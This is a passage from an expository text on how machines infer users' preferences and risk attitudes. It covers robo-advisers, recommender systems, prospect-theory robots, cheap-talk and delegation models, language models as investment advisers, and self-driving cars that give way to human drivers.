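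"Responding more to her cues" is also an odd description of the best strategy in the block task. The pragmatic machine's belief changes more than the literal machine's, but its action is always SIDE. The literal machine varies its action in a way that cancels her choice, and she gains control because the pragmatic machine does not. The paper offers no proof that a pragmatic machine gives the user more control outside the class of games covered by its theorem. Its tests compare calculated beliefs in the block task and involve no people.

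In the block task, a simple remedy would be for the machine to announce that it will put its block at the SIDE. Anyone who can picture the finished shape would then know where to put her own block, without reasoning about what the machine will infer. More generally, Milli and Dragan recommend making machines easier to teach instead of having them assume more about the teacher.

### Do people teach machines without being asked?

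The participants who taught in the tile experiment were told by the researchers that someone would learn from them, and the learner was another person. The experiment therefore does not show whether people adapt to a machine on their own initiative.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone first listened for five minutes as they would on their usual music service. Before a second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told the rest nothing new. The songs were chosen at random in both sessions, so differences between the groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

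People who thought the algorithm was learning from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who thought it was learning from listening time, although nobody had asked them to teach it. Separately, the half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end behaved differently from those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like so that they won't see too much of the same.

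This is good evidence that many users don't act as if they were alone. It is weaker evidence that they teach as the theory assumes, by correctly predicting the machine's inference and choosing the most useful signal. Cen and colleagues measured whether behaviour changed, which would include changes based on a mistaken idea of the algorithm. A machine that treated such behaviour as accurate teaching could be more wrong about the user's preferences than one that took it literally.

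People also teach things other than their own preferences. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI to make offers changed those decisions so that it would learn to be fair, even when they would never benefit from its offers themselves. The change persisted when they played again later and knew that no AI was learning from them. A pragmatic machine would misread such a person, because she still acts as if she were teaching when she no longer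 is.

In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether people plan this teaching deliberately. This time the AI was learning how to *respond* to offers, including, for some participants, offers they would make in a later session. Someone who wanted to maximise her earnings should have accepted unfair offers, both to take the money now and to train the AI to accept low offers from her later. Across three experiments, participants tended to reject unfair offers instead. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate planning. The ladder, by contrast, assumes that a teacher plans for the machine's response and the rewards that follow from it.

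Even a user who plans her teaching needs to know what the machine already believes. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies teachers who show a machine two ways of doing a task and indicate the better one. In simulation, the machine needed about half as many rounds with a teacher who knew exactly what it believed as it did when it chose its own comparisons. The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, because none of them saw what the machine had learned from the others, so they spent rounds on things it had already learned.

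Their remedy is for the machine to tell the teacher something about its own belief, chosen to correct whatever she is most likely to have wrong. They tested this with 101 people, who took turns teaching with a simulated second teacher. The machine's belief ended up closer to the true preferences when it made these targeted statements than when it said nothing or gave a plain summary of its belief. In the rounds when a participant was teaching, the targeted statements were still better than silence but no better than the plain summary.

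## How can a machine learn a user's attitude to risk, and when should it ask her?

So far, a passenger who chooses SAFE at the fork has counted as averse, because only a user whose θ is above 1/60 rates SAFE better. This assumes she has the same information about the roads as the taxi. Suppose a tolerant passenger (θ = 0.01) was once stuck in a bad jam on the RISKY route and now believes its variance is 700, when it is 400. She rates RISKY at 30 + 0.01 × 700 = 37 and SAFE at 36, so she also takes SAFE.

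### Attitude, belief and error

Let V be the variance that she believes the RISKY route has. She prefers SAFE when

$$\theta\,(V - 100) > 5,$$

so her choice carries information about this product but not about θ or V separately. A passenger with θ = 0.01 and V = 700 and another with θ = 0.02 and V = 400 both rate SAFE better by exactly 1. They would behave identically at this fork however often the taxi watched them.

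She may also have made a mistake. A tolerant passenger who has the right figures but is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 takes SAFE about 27% of the time.

The taxi should respond differently in each case. If she is averse, it should take SAFE in future. If she is tolerant and has the wrong figures, or pressed the wrong button, RISKY is still the better road for her, and the taxi knows this even if she doesn't. A few tests would tell the three cases apart:

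| Test | She is averse | She overestimates the variance | She made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same fork again | SAFE | SAFE | Usually RISKY |
| Show her the taxi's figures first | SAFE | RISKY | Usually RISKY |
| Offer another uncertain road, which she knows well | Avoids it | Takes it | Usually takes it |

Tolls would give more precise information. If the taxi adds a toll to SAFE and raises it until she switches, she switches when the toll reaches θ(V − 100) − 5. An averse passenger with the right figures switches at 10, and the tolerant one who believes in a variance of 700 switches at 1. Once the taxi has shown her the figures, V is 400 and θ is (toll + 5)/300, so the taxi learns the value of θ and not just which side of 1/60 it lies on. The taxi can also estimate how prone she is to error from how abruptly her choices change around the switching point.

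A machine that ignores attitudes to risk has to explain her choices in some other way. If it assumes that she cares only about expected cost, it might conclude that the RISKY route has some hidden drawback worth at least 5 to her. Suppose the city then fixes the junction that causes the jams, so that the route always costs 30. An averse passenger would now rate it at 30, against 40 for SAFE, but the machine would go on avoiding it. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes people care only about expected cost, and therefore can't reveal their attitudes to risk. Their machine instead learns a utility function, a curve that converts outcomes into value and whose shape expresses the person's attitude. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) adds another unknown, the number of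 steps a person reasons ahead about other people, and tries to recover it from demonstrations, along with her rewards and risk parameters.

### Is a question worth asking?

All of these tests take up the user's time. Suppose that 70% of passengers are tolerant, nobody can override the taxi, and a passenger loses k by answering a question about her type. If the taxi doesn't ask, it takes SAFE, and the average loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. An accurate answer removes this loss, so the question is worth asking if k is below 1.4, or below 1.4n if the taxi can use the answer for n trips.

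The value of asking falls quickly as answers become less reliable. If passengers describe themselves correctly 90% of the time, a taxi that follows their answers has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.44, so the question is worth 0.96. At 70% accuracy it is worth only 0.08. Below about 68% it is worth nothing, because a question has value only if an answer would change what the machine does, and the taxi should then take SAFE whatever the passenger answers.

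Asking also takes effort from every user, whereas only those with the wrong default need to override it. Asking is therefore most worthwhile when a user can't easily see that the default is wrong. Passengers notice which road they are on, but an investor whose portfolio is too risky for her may not find out until the market falls.

### The robo-adviser

A robo-adviser is a program that invests a client's money. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) report in *Robo-advising* that firms offering these programs usually measure risk tolerance with an online questionnaire, which may ask how the client would react to a large loss. They cite evidence that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, and an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated scores for the same investor. In their model, the machine learns from real portfolio choices instead.

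Each month the market is in one of several states, such as calm or volatile. The machine either invests the client's money itself or asks her to choose a portfolio, which takes time and effort worth κ to her. Her θ may differ between market states, since investors tend to accept more risk when markets have done well. When asked, she makes mistakes because she picks the best portfolio for a random value θ̃, which equals her true θ only on average.

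The machine can work out θ̃ exactly from her choice, because she has many portfolios to choose from and not just two roads. Suppose she divides her money between stocks, with mean return μ and variance σ², and a safe asset with return r. If she maximises the mean return minus θ̃ times the variance, the best share to put in stocks is

$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{2\tilde\theta\sigma^2}.$$

Each share between 0 and 1 corresponds to a different θ̃. (The values of θ are much larger here than at the fork, because monthly returns are small fractions and their variances are tiny.)

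The algorithm is simple:

1. The machine looks at the current market state.
2. If it has asked fewer than C times in this state, it asks again, works out θ̃ from her choice and adds it to a running average for the state.
3. Otherwise, it rounds the average to the nearest possible θ and buys the best portfolio for that value.

The algorithm is compared with an adviser that knew θ from the start. Alsabah and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's expected reward over the next τ months is within ε of this adviser's in all but a limited number of months. If C is large enough, the limit is proportional to τ²/ε times the total number of questions. Comparable limits for general planning problems grow with τ⁶/ε². The limit grows more slowly here because one small investor's trades don't move the market, so a bad decision this month does not lead to a worse market next month.

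The guarantee limits how many months can be bad, but it takes little account of how much she loses in them. The authors acknowledge that an investor with a short horizon might prefer a slower algorithm that disturbs her less while it learns.

### Why five questions are enough

The theory asks for an enormous C. Suppose that neighbouring values of θ are ξ apart and that her answers have variance σ<sub>θ</sub>². The average of N answers then has variance σ<sub>θ</sub>²/N. To round to the correct value, the machine needs an average within ξ/2 of the truth. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it misses is at most 4σ<sub>θ</sub>²/(Nξ²), so for a failure probability of at most δ it is enough to ask

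$$1 + \frac{4\sigma_\theta^2}{\delta\,\xi^2}$$

times. In the paper's simulation, θ runs from 2.2 to 8.3 in steps of 0.1, and her answers are spread evenly over values up to 3 away from the truth. This gives a variance of 3.1 (except near the ends of the scale, where the paper narrows the spread). With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 24,800 questions for each market state. At one question a month, that would take more than two thousand years.

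The paper's second bound uses the range R of possible answers instead of their variance. The printed formula is (2R/ξ²) ln(2/δ), but the proof requires R² in place of R. With R = 6 here, the corrected bound is about 26,600.

In the simulation, the machine asks five times per market state. Alsabah and colleagues based the simulation's settings on business-cycle data and the investment firm Vanguard's market forecasts. The market has three states, with low, medium and high volatility, and each lasts about a year on average. To estimate κ, they assumed that choosing a portfolio takes an hour a month and valued that hour at $29.51, based on the median US household income. They divided this by an average account of $37,500 to get about 0.08% of the investment per question. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the machine's yearly reward came very close to the omniscient adviser's within two years.

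The paper attributes the gap between 24,800 and 5 to conservative bounds, which have to hold for any distribution of mistakes, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap. Under a normal approximation for the mistakes in the simulation, the machine would still need about 4,800 answers to find the exact θ with 95% probability. The average of five answers is typically off by about 0.8, or eight steps of the scale, and rounds to the correct value only about one time in twenty.

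The main reason five questions are enough is that a near miss costs so little. Take an investor with θ = 5.2 in the medium-volatility market, where stocks return 0.875% a month with a standard deviation of 4% and the safe asset returns 0.2%. Using the paper's figures, one can calculate how much a wrong estimate lowers her risk-adjusted return on $37,500:

| Machine's estimate of θ | Share in stocks | Loss per month |
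|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (correct) | 41% | $0 |
| 5.3 | 40% | $0.02 |
| 6.0 | 35% | $0.91 |
| 4.4 | 48% | $1.70 |

For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error. After five questions she loses about $1.40 a month on average. A sixth would save her about 28 cents a month but take $30 of her time, so it would need nearly nine years of medium-volatility markets to pay for itself. An estimate of 5.3 is a failure under the bound, although it costs her two cents. Halving ξ would quadruple the bound, but in the paper's own test, steps finer than 0.1 brought almost no benefit.

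A small error in estimating θ also does little harm at the fork. A passenger with θ = 0.018 should take SAFE, but if the taxi estimates her θ at 0.016 and takes RISKY, she loses only 0.4. The taxi is most likely to choose the wrong road for users near the switching point, who lose the least from that mistake.

The same arithmetic explains why the adviser in the simulation did better than an investor who chose her own portfolio every month, even when choosing took her no time. In the example above, an investor who acts on a new mistake each month loses about $12 a month. The adviser loses less because it averages five of her mistakes, which partly cancel out.

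Averaging doesn't help if her mistakes all go the same way. Suppose an investor with θ = 3 believes that stocks are twice as variable as they are. She then always chooses the portfolio that would suit θ = 6, and the machine concludes with growing confidence that her θ is 6. This costs her about $22 a month, however many questions the machine asks. The problem doesn't arise in the model because it is assumed that she and the machine agree about the market and that she is right about herself on average. According to a footnote in the paper, the analysis extends to investors who consistently overestimate or underestimate their risk preference, but the machine would have to learn the size of that bias from something other than their portfolio choices.

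### An investor who does not think ahead

This investor acts alone, not as a player in a game. Each month she picks whichever portfolio seems best to her, and the machine is literal, taking her choices at face value.

An investor who understood the algorithm might depart from her ideal portfolio to correct its estimate of θ. Suppose her true θ is 5.2 but her first four answers average 5.8. If her fifth choice implied a θ of 2.8, the average would be exactly right. But she would have to hold 75% in stocks for a month, which would cost her about $38 and save her only about 40 cents in each later month in that market state. A full correction is hardly worthwhile, but a partial one probably is, because a small departure from her ideal portfolio costs almost nothing. The person who could make two paperclips, two staples or one of each had a similar reason to make one of each. If many investors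 did this, each investor's answers would no longer be independent readings of her θ, and the paper's bounds on the number of questions would no longer apply without modification.

Alsabah and colleagues suggest using the same framework for self-driving taxis. A passenger sees the result of her answer within minutes, so she may be more likely than an investor to start thinking about what the machine will learn.

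### When one number is not enough

So far θ has been a single number that applies to every risk. Real people can be cautious about one gamble and reckless about another. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, models this by changing both the outcomes and the probabilities. In the version that Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave to robots, a gain of R has the value R<sup>α</sup>, with α between 0 and 1, and a probability p of a gain receives the weight

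$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When α is below 1, each extra point matters less to the user than the one before. When γ is below 1, she gives unlikely events too much weight and likely ones too little. Losses have their own exponents and an extra factor λ. If λ is above 1, a loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her.

The extra parameters make identification harder. In one of the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, people could build a stable tower of cups for a sure 20 points or an unstable one for a 20% chance of 105. The unstable tower is worth slightly more on average (21 points). Here are two invented people who both prefer the stable tower, along with how they would rate a second choice:

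| | Sure 20 | 20% chance of 105 | Sure 5 | 5% chance of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points matter less (α = 0.5, γ = 1) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Distorted probabilities (α = 1, γ = 0.3) | 20 | 15.0 | 5 | 14.2 |

The first person also takes the sure 5, while the second takes the long shot. A machine that saw only the first choice could not tell the two people apart. Under a mean-variance model, a user who preferred the stable tower would have to refuse the long shot, so if she accepted it, no single θ would describe her.

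### Robots that expect caution

Kwon and colleagues compared prospect theory with a Boltzmann-rational model in which choices depend only on expected reward. In their first study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Stopping meant a late fee, while going on risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The chance of red was either 95%, which made stopping the better choice on average, or 5%, which made going on better. The researchers also varied whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time, and whether they knew the exact probability, saw a record of earlier cars (such as 19 red lights in 380) or had no figures.

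In every condition, most people stopped. Kwon and colleagues give percentages for some conditions in a later version of the paper, and these range from 55% to 80%. The two models predicted equally well when the chance of red was 95%, but prospect theory did much better when it was 5%, because it allowed for people who gave too much weight to the unlikely ticket.

The condition with a stated probability is the most useful for learning attitudes to risk, because misinformation alone can't explain why a driver stops when she knows the chance is 5%. She might stop because she dislikes running red lights, but when one option was far better on average, people chose it 93% of the time. This suggests that most of them were responding to the payoffs, and that attitudes to risk had the most effect when the options had similar average payoffs.

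The cup task applied this to a real collaboration, in which a robot arm tried to predict which cup the person would pick up and reach for a different one. Online, 84% of the 50 participants chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, where ten people worked with the robot, they chose it in 75% of trials. A robot that expected them to maximise average points often reached for the same cup as they did. With the prospect-theory robot, they finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the team as more efficient, but their preference for that robot narrowly missed statistical significance.

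The result shows that expecting caution is better than expecting none, but it doesn't show that prospect theory is the right model of caution. A Boltzmann-rational user can never choose the option with the lower average more than half the time, whatever her β, so the baseline could not predict 84%. Its score on the online choices was roughly what random guessing would get. A mean-variance model with one θ could also have predicted the stable tower, but the study did not test one. Kwon and colleagues warn that prospect theory's extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce. They also fitted each model to the whole group's choices, so the robot learned how people in general respond to risk, not how its particular partner does.

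The paper calls the stable tower suboptimal and the preference for it a bias. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, the same choice would express a preference that the machine should serve. The difference doesn't matter for predicting which cup someone will pick up, but it matters a great deal when a machine chooses on the user's behalf, because the machine has to decide whether to reproduce her distortion of a 5% risk or correct it. The model of Alsabah and colleagues is a compromise in which the machine corrects random variation around her average θ but accepts the average itself.

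### Getting a partner's attitude wrong

*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) describes a machine that infers an individual partner's risk bias while they work together. In simulations with partners whose bias was unknown, this machine coordinated better than one that assumed they were rational, and it acted more in line with their attitudes to risk. An earlier paper, *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, used a theoretical model and found that prospect-theory biases and reasoning about others can both help self-interested people coordinate, so a bias does not necessarily harm a team's coordination.

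Smith and Zhang describe their method and a test with people in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine rates an action by the average value of the situations that may follow. Smith and Zhang replace this average with a prospect-theory value and repeat the training for many parameter settings. This produces a range of simulated partners, from reckless to timid, without any data from people. Each partner makes some errors and reasons only a limited number of steps about the other player.

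The test examined the effect of a wrong inference by the machine. The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which they had to pursue a target together with a robot. Some were in a risk-averse condition and some in a risk-seeking one, and the robot's model of them was either right or wrong. With the wrong model, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. People also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. When the robot had the wrong model, teams with a risk-averse human took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking human took fewer, against the human's wishes in both cases.

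The researchers could not assign people attitudes to risk, so they used information to try to make them behave cautiously or take risks. They told the risk-averse group that there was a high chance of a large penalty and the risk-seeking group that there was a low chance of a small one. They had to exclude eight further people who did not behave as their condition required. The information changed what people believed about the game, so they resembled the tolerant passenger who thought the variance was 700. The experiment is good evidence that a robot does harm when it mispredicts how cautious its partner will be, but it can't show whether a robot could tell a cautious attitude from a pessimistic belief.

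### Language models as advisers

A person who asks a chatbot where to invest her savings usually says something about herself first. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested how language models use this information. The study generated 1,000 imaginary clients whose ages, incomes, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. OpenAI's GPT-4o and three models from the later GPT-5.4 family then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo trained simpler statistical models to predict these portfolios and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

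For most of the models, the client's own statement of her risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. These models gave aggressive clients stocks and cautious clients bonds. Age and investment horizon mattered much less, and income hardly mattered at all. The largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight more evenly. Letting the models search the web made the portfolios more diversified, but for all three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

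Ross and Lo object that legal standards for investment advice require an adviser to consider all of a client's circumstances. Relying on risk tolerance is less clearly a mistake in the mean-variance model, where the best share in stocks depends only on the market and θ, so a robo-adviser that knew a client's θ would also ignore her age and income. But a client's description of herself measures θ poorly, and her willingness to take risks also differs from her ability to absorb a loss. A client who calls herself adventurous but needs the money next year shouldn't hold the same portfolio as one who won't touch it for thirty years.

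If the user doesn't state her attitude, the model has to fall back on some default. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models from 2024 a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses for its clients. Each model answered it 100 times in the role of an investor. These are the average risk-tolerance scores, where a higher score means more tolerance:

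| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An individual investor" | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

All three models responded strongly to a stated attitude. They also inferred an attitude from wealth when they had no other information, much as the taxi uses its prior. This is compatible with Ross and Lo's findings. Their clients always stated their risk tolerance, and the models may use other facts mainly when that statement is missing. But Cho and colleagues had the models answer as the investor, not advise her. Neither experiment tested whether a model can learn a real person's attitude from a series of her choices, as the robo-adviser does.

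A model may also have its own attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave models a drone-navigation task and an investment task. In both, the model first assessed how risky the situation was and then decided what to do. This separates belief from attitude, as showing the passenger the figures did at the fork. The paper found attitudes stable enough to measure and reproduce. An assistant with such an attitude could shift a user's decisions towards it whenever she left the choice open.

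A model that gives cautious answers may not weigh risks as people do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble that people will pay only a small amount to play even though its expected payoff is infinite. They changed details such as the number of rounds and the player's starting money to see whether models that gave human-looking answers also reached them in a human-like way. They caution that similar answers need not come from similar ways of deciding. An assistant that matched a user's attitude on one kind of gamble might therefore not match it on the next.

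Developers can change a model's attitude to risk to some extent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared instructions in the prompt, worked examples and further training, and found that further training had the strongest and most stable effect. But training changes the model for everyone who uses that version, so a company would need a separate version for each attitude. A prompt is less reliable, but it can be different for every user.

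## When does a user gain by misstating what she wants?

A user can safely tell the machine her type as long as the machine rates outcomes exactly as she does. Suppose instead that the taxi's manufacturer fears being sued after a bad journey and programs the taxi to add 0.01 to every passenger's θ. A tolerant passenger has θ = 0.01, so the taxi uses 0.02. RISKY scores 30 + 0.02 × 400 = 38 and SAFE scores 35 + 0.02 × 100 = 37, so the taxi takes SAFE even if it is certain that she is tolerant, and she loses 2 by her own rating.

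If the taxi believed whatever θ she reported, she could get RISKY by claiming one below about 0.0067, because the taxi's figure would then stay under the switching point of 1/60. Every passenger whose true θ is between 0.0067 and 0.0167 gains from this lie. The others have no reason to lie, because they and the taxi already prefer the same road.

A taxi that expects the lie will respond differently. Suppose that some passengers are bold, with θ = 0.005. The taxi agrees with them that RISKY is better (it rates RISKY at 36 and SAFE at 36.5, and lower is better), so tolerant passengers call themselves bold to get RISKY. By the taxi's rating, the wrong route is worse by 1 for a tolerant passenger and by 0.5 for a bold one. It should therefore believe passengers who say they are bold only if more than two-thirds of them are telling the truth. If fewer are, it takes everyone down SAFE, and the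 tolerant passengers' incentive to lie leaves each bold passenger worse off by 3.5.

### What she can still say

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed sender reveals to a receiver whose interests differ from hers. The sender can say anything without penalty (economists call this *cheap talk*), and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible types into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval she is in.

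Suppose a robo-adviser's client would like to hold t percent of her money in stocks, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A high t means a high tolerance for risk, so t runs in the opposite direction to θ. The adviser's ideal share is always 5 percentage points lower than the client's. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the actual share and that party's ideal share.

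The user can't credibly state an exact number. If the adviser believed every number, she would ask for 5 points more than she wanted. If it subtracted 5 points to allow for this, she would add another 5, and so on.

Vaguer statements can be credible. Suppose that she says "low" if t is below x, "medium" if it is between x and y, and "high" if it is above y. After "low", the adviser estimates her t at x/2 and invests x/2 − 5. After "medium", it invests (x + y)/2 − 5. A client whose t is exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, or her neighbours on one side would switch. The two portfolios must therefore be equally far from x:

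$$x - \left(\tfrac{x}{2} - 5\right) = \left(\tfrac{x+y}{2} - 5\right) - x.$$

This simplifies to y − x = x + 20, so the "medium" interval is 20 points longer than the "low" one. The same calculation at y makes the "high" interval another 20 points longer. The three lengths add up to 100, so 3x + 60 = 100, which gives x ≈ 13.3 and y ≈ 46.7. (On a scale from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.05 and the boundaries are 0.13 and 0.47.)

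| Message | Clients who send it | Share the adviser puts in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0% to 13.3% | 1.7% |
| "Medium" | 13.3% to 46.7% | 25% |
| "High" | 46.7% to 100% | 68.3% |

Each interval is longer than the one before by four times the bias. A fourth message is therefore impossible, because even if the first interval had no length, the other three would need 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points. With a bias of 1 point, up to seven messages are possible, and with a bias of 25 points or more, messages can't convey any information.

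The intervals are shortest for cautious clients, because a client who wants more risk than the adviser would give her has little reason to pretend she wants less. At the other end, a client who wants all her money in stocks can't distinguish herself from one who wants half in stocks.

The client is worse off because she can lie. Her average loss with three messages is 184, and it would be 25 if the adviser knew what she wanted. The same game also has an equilibrium with two messages, divided at 40%, and one in which the adviser ignores her. Both parties do better on average with three messages, but nothing in the game guarantees that they will find that equilibrium.

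### Signals that cost something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to models in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. A client's real portfolio choices fall between the two, because a misleading choice leaves her with the wrong portfolio for a while.

Suppose that she chooses her own portfolio in the first month and the adviser chooses in the second, after seeing what she did. In one equilibrium she holds 5 points more in stocks than she wants. The adviser deducts those 5 points, works out t exactly, and then invests 5 points less than t. She loses 25 in each month. An honest choice would be worse for her, because the adviser would still deduct the exaggeration it expected and end up 10 points below t, for a loss of 100. So she exaggerates even though it fools nobody. If the adviser were going to rely on that one choice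 for three months, she would exaggerate by 15 points. (This breaks down for clients who want nearly everything in stocks, because they have no room to exaggerate.)

A tolerant passenger still overrides the extra-cautious taxi's SAFE default if the trouble of doing so is less than 2, so the taxi can't keep her on that road. If the taxi counts passengers' trouble as well as its own rating of the roads, it does best with the default that most passengers want, as does a taxi with no caution of its own. With 70% tolerant passengers and an override trouble of 1, the RISKY default averages 39.2 on the taxi's rating and the SAFE default averages 39.6.

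When the override cost is above 2, tolerant passengers accept SAFE, and the taxi defaults to SAFE regardless of how many passengers are tolerant. A small change in the override cost can therefore determine whether the manufacturer's caution has any effect.

### Letting her choose within limits

The adviser could also stop asking and let the client decide, perhaps within limits. Economists call this *delegation*, a problem Bengt Holmström set out in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). In the example, the best limit for the adviser is a cap of 90% in stocks. Clients who want more than 90% want 95% on average, and the adviser would like them to hold 5 points less, which is 90%.

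These are the average losses under each arrangement. In the override row, the default is 50% in stocks, and changing it is as bad for the client as being 10 percentage points away from the stock share she wants. Both figures in that row include the trouble of changing the default.

| Arrangement | Client's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 858 | 833 |
| Cheap talk with three messages | 184 | 159 |
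| Default with overrides | 87 | 112 |
| Client chooses freely | 0 | 25 |
| Client chooses up to 90% | 3 | 23 |
| Adviser knows t | 25 | 0 |

Even the adviser does much better by giving up control completely than by keeping it and asking the user. If it gives up control, the share is 5 points higher than it would like, whereas with cheap talk the error is often far larger. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that this holds more generally when the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better for the adviser up to a bias of about 29 points, and talk stops carrying information before the bias gets that large.

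Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. If a designer let users choose but had the machine block choices it rated poorly, users would choose with the veto in mind, and their choices would reveal less about what they want.

*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes an exception, in which a minister hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, then for some degrees of disagreement the minister does better by relying on the filtered message than by delegating.

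The case for delegation also depends on the client being right about what suits her. If she overestimates how variable stocks are, the adviser should probably show her the correct figures before it lets her choose.

### Do people adapt what they tell machines?

In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, described earlier, participants who believed that the algorithm relied on likes and dislikes used those buttons on 2.9 more songs than participants who were told nothing about it. Those who believed that it relied on listening time used the buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than the uninformed group. The averages for the two informed groups were 11.7 and 6.4 songs, a ratio of about 1.8 (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The instructions for the listening-time group didn't mention the buttons, so those participants weren't using them less just because the researchers had hinted that they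 should.

Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, which suggests they gave up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. The extra ratings came mostly from people who often used music services and so had more to gain (4.7 more songs, against 1.5 for infrequent users).

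One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people were acting strategically, those who expected recommendations should have reacted more strongly to the description of the algorithm, because only they would benefit from steering it. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. They suggest people brought habits from real services, where they assume that likes matter most. Some participants may therefore have followed a routine that usually works, without planning for this algorithm.

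None of this amounts to misstating a preference, since someone who presses "like" more often may like all of those songs. The survey afterwards provides clearer cases. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk, so they said something false to help the algorithm reach the right conclusion. Another "liked" videos they disliked so that YouTube couldn't work out their taste, and others used private browsing or kept several accounts. People who hide a song they enjoy because they expect too many similar ones are closer to the client with the over-cautious adviser. They expect the machine to respond in a way they don't want, and change their message to compensate.

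How common this is remains uncertain. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the survey answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of participants as adapting their behaviour in daily life, 28% as not adapting and 25% as unclear, but the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The experiment also can't show whether adapting helped anyone, because the songs in the listening sessions were random.

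An investor who thinks a robo-adviser too cautious could also overstate her risk tolerance on its questionnaire. Her answers would then show more tolerance than her real portfolio does. But honest investors would show the same gap, because people tend to be bolder in hypothetical choices. To detect deliberate misstatement, a researcher would have to vary what people believe about how the machine will use their answers, as Cen and colleagues did.

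### Drivers and cars that always give way

A machine's caution can also change the behaviour of people it does not serve. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled human drivers who repeatedly meet self-driving cars. In each encounter, the driver and the car each give way or push ahead. Over time, drivers shift towards whichever behaviour has benefited them more. They don't account for the small risk of a crash, because few of them have enough experience to estimate it.

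In a case that represents an intersection with stop signs, the simulated payoffs and risks were:

| Driver, car | Driver's payoff | Car's payoff | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Driver pushes ahead, car gives way | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.109% |
| Driver gives way, car pushes ahead | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Both push ahead | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.147% |

If the car always gives way, a driver scores 96.8 by pushing ahead and 65.5 by giving way. Zhang and colleagues prove that all drivers eventually push ahead. The crash risk then rises from 0.078% to 0.109%, although the designers made the car yield to keep everyone safe.

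The proposed remedy is to make the car less predictable. With these numbers, a driver does better by giving way if the car gives way less than about 74% of the time. If the car stays just under that rate, drivers learn to give way and the crash risk settles at about 0.086%. The remaining excess risk comes from the quarter of encounters in which the car pushes ahead, and a manufacturer might find this behavior hard to defend in court.

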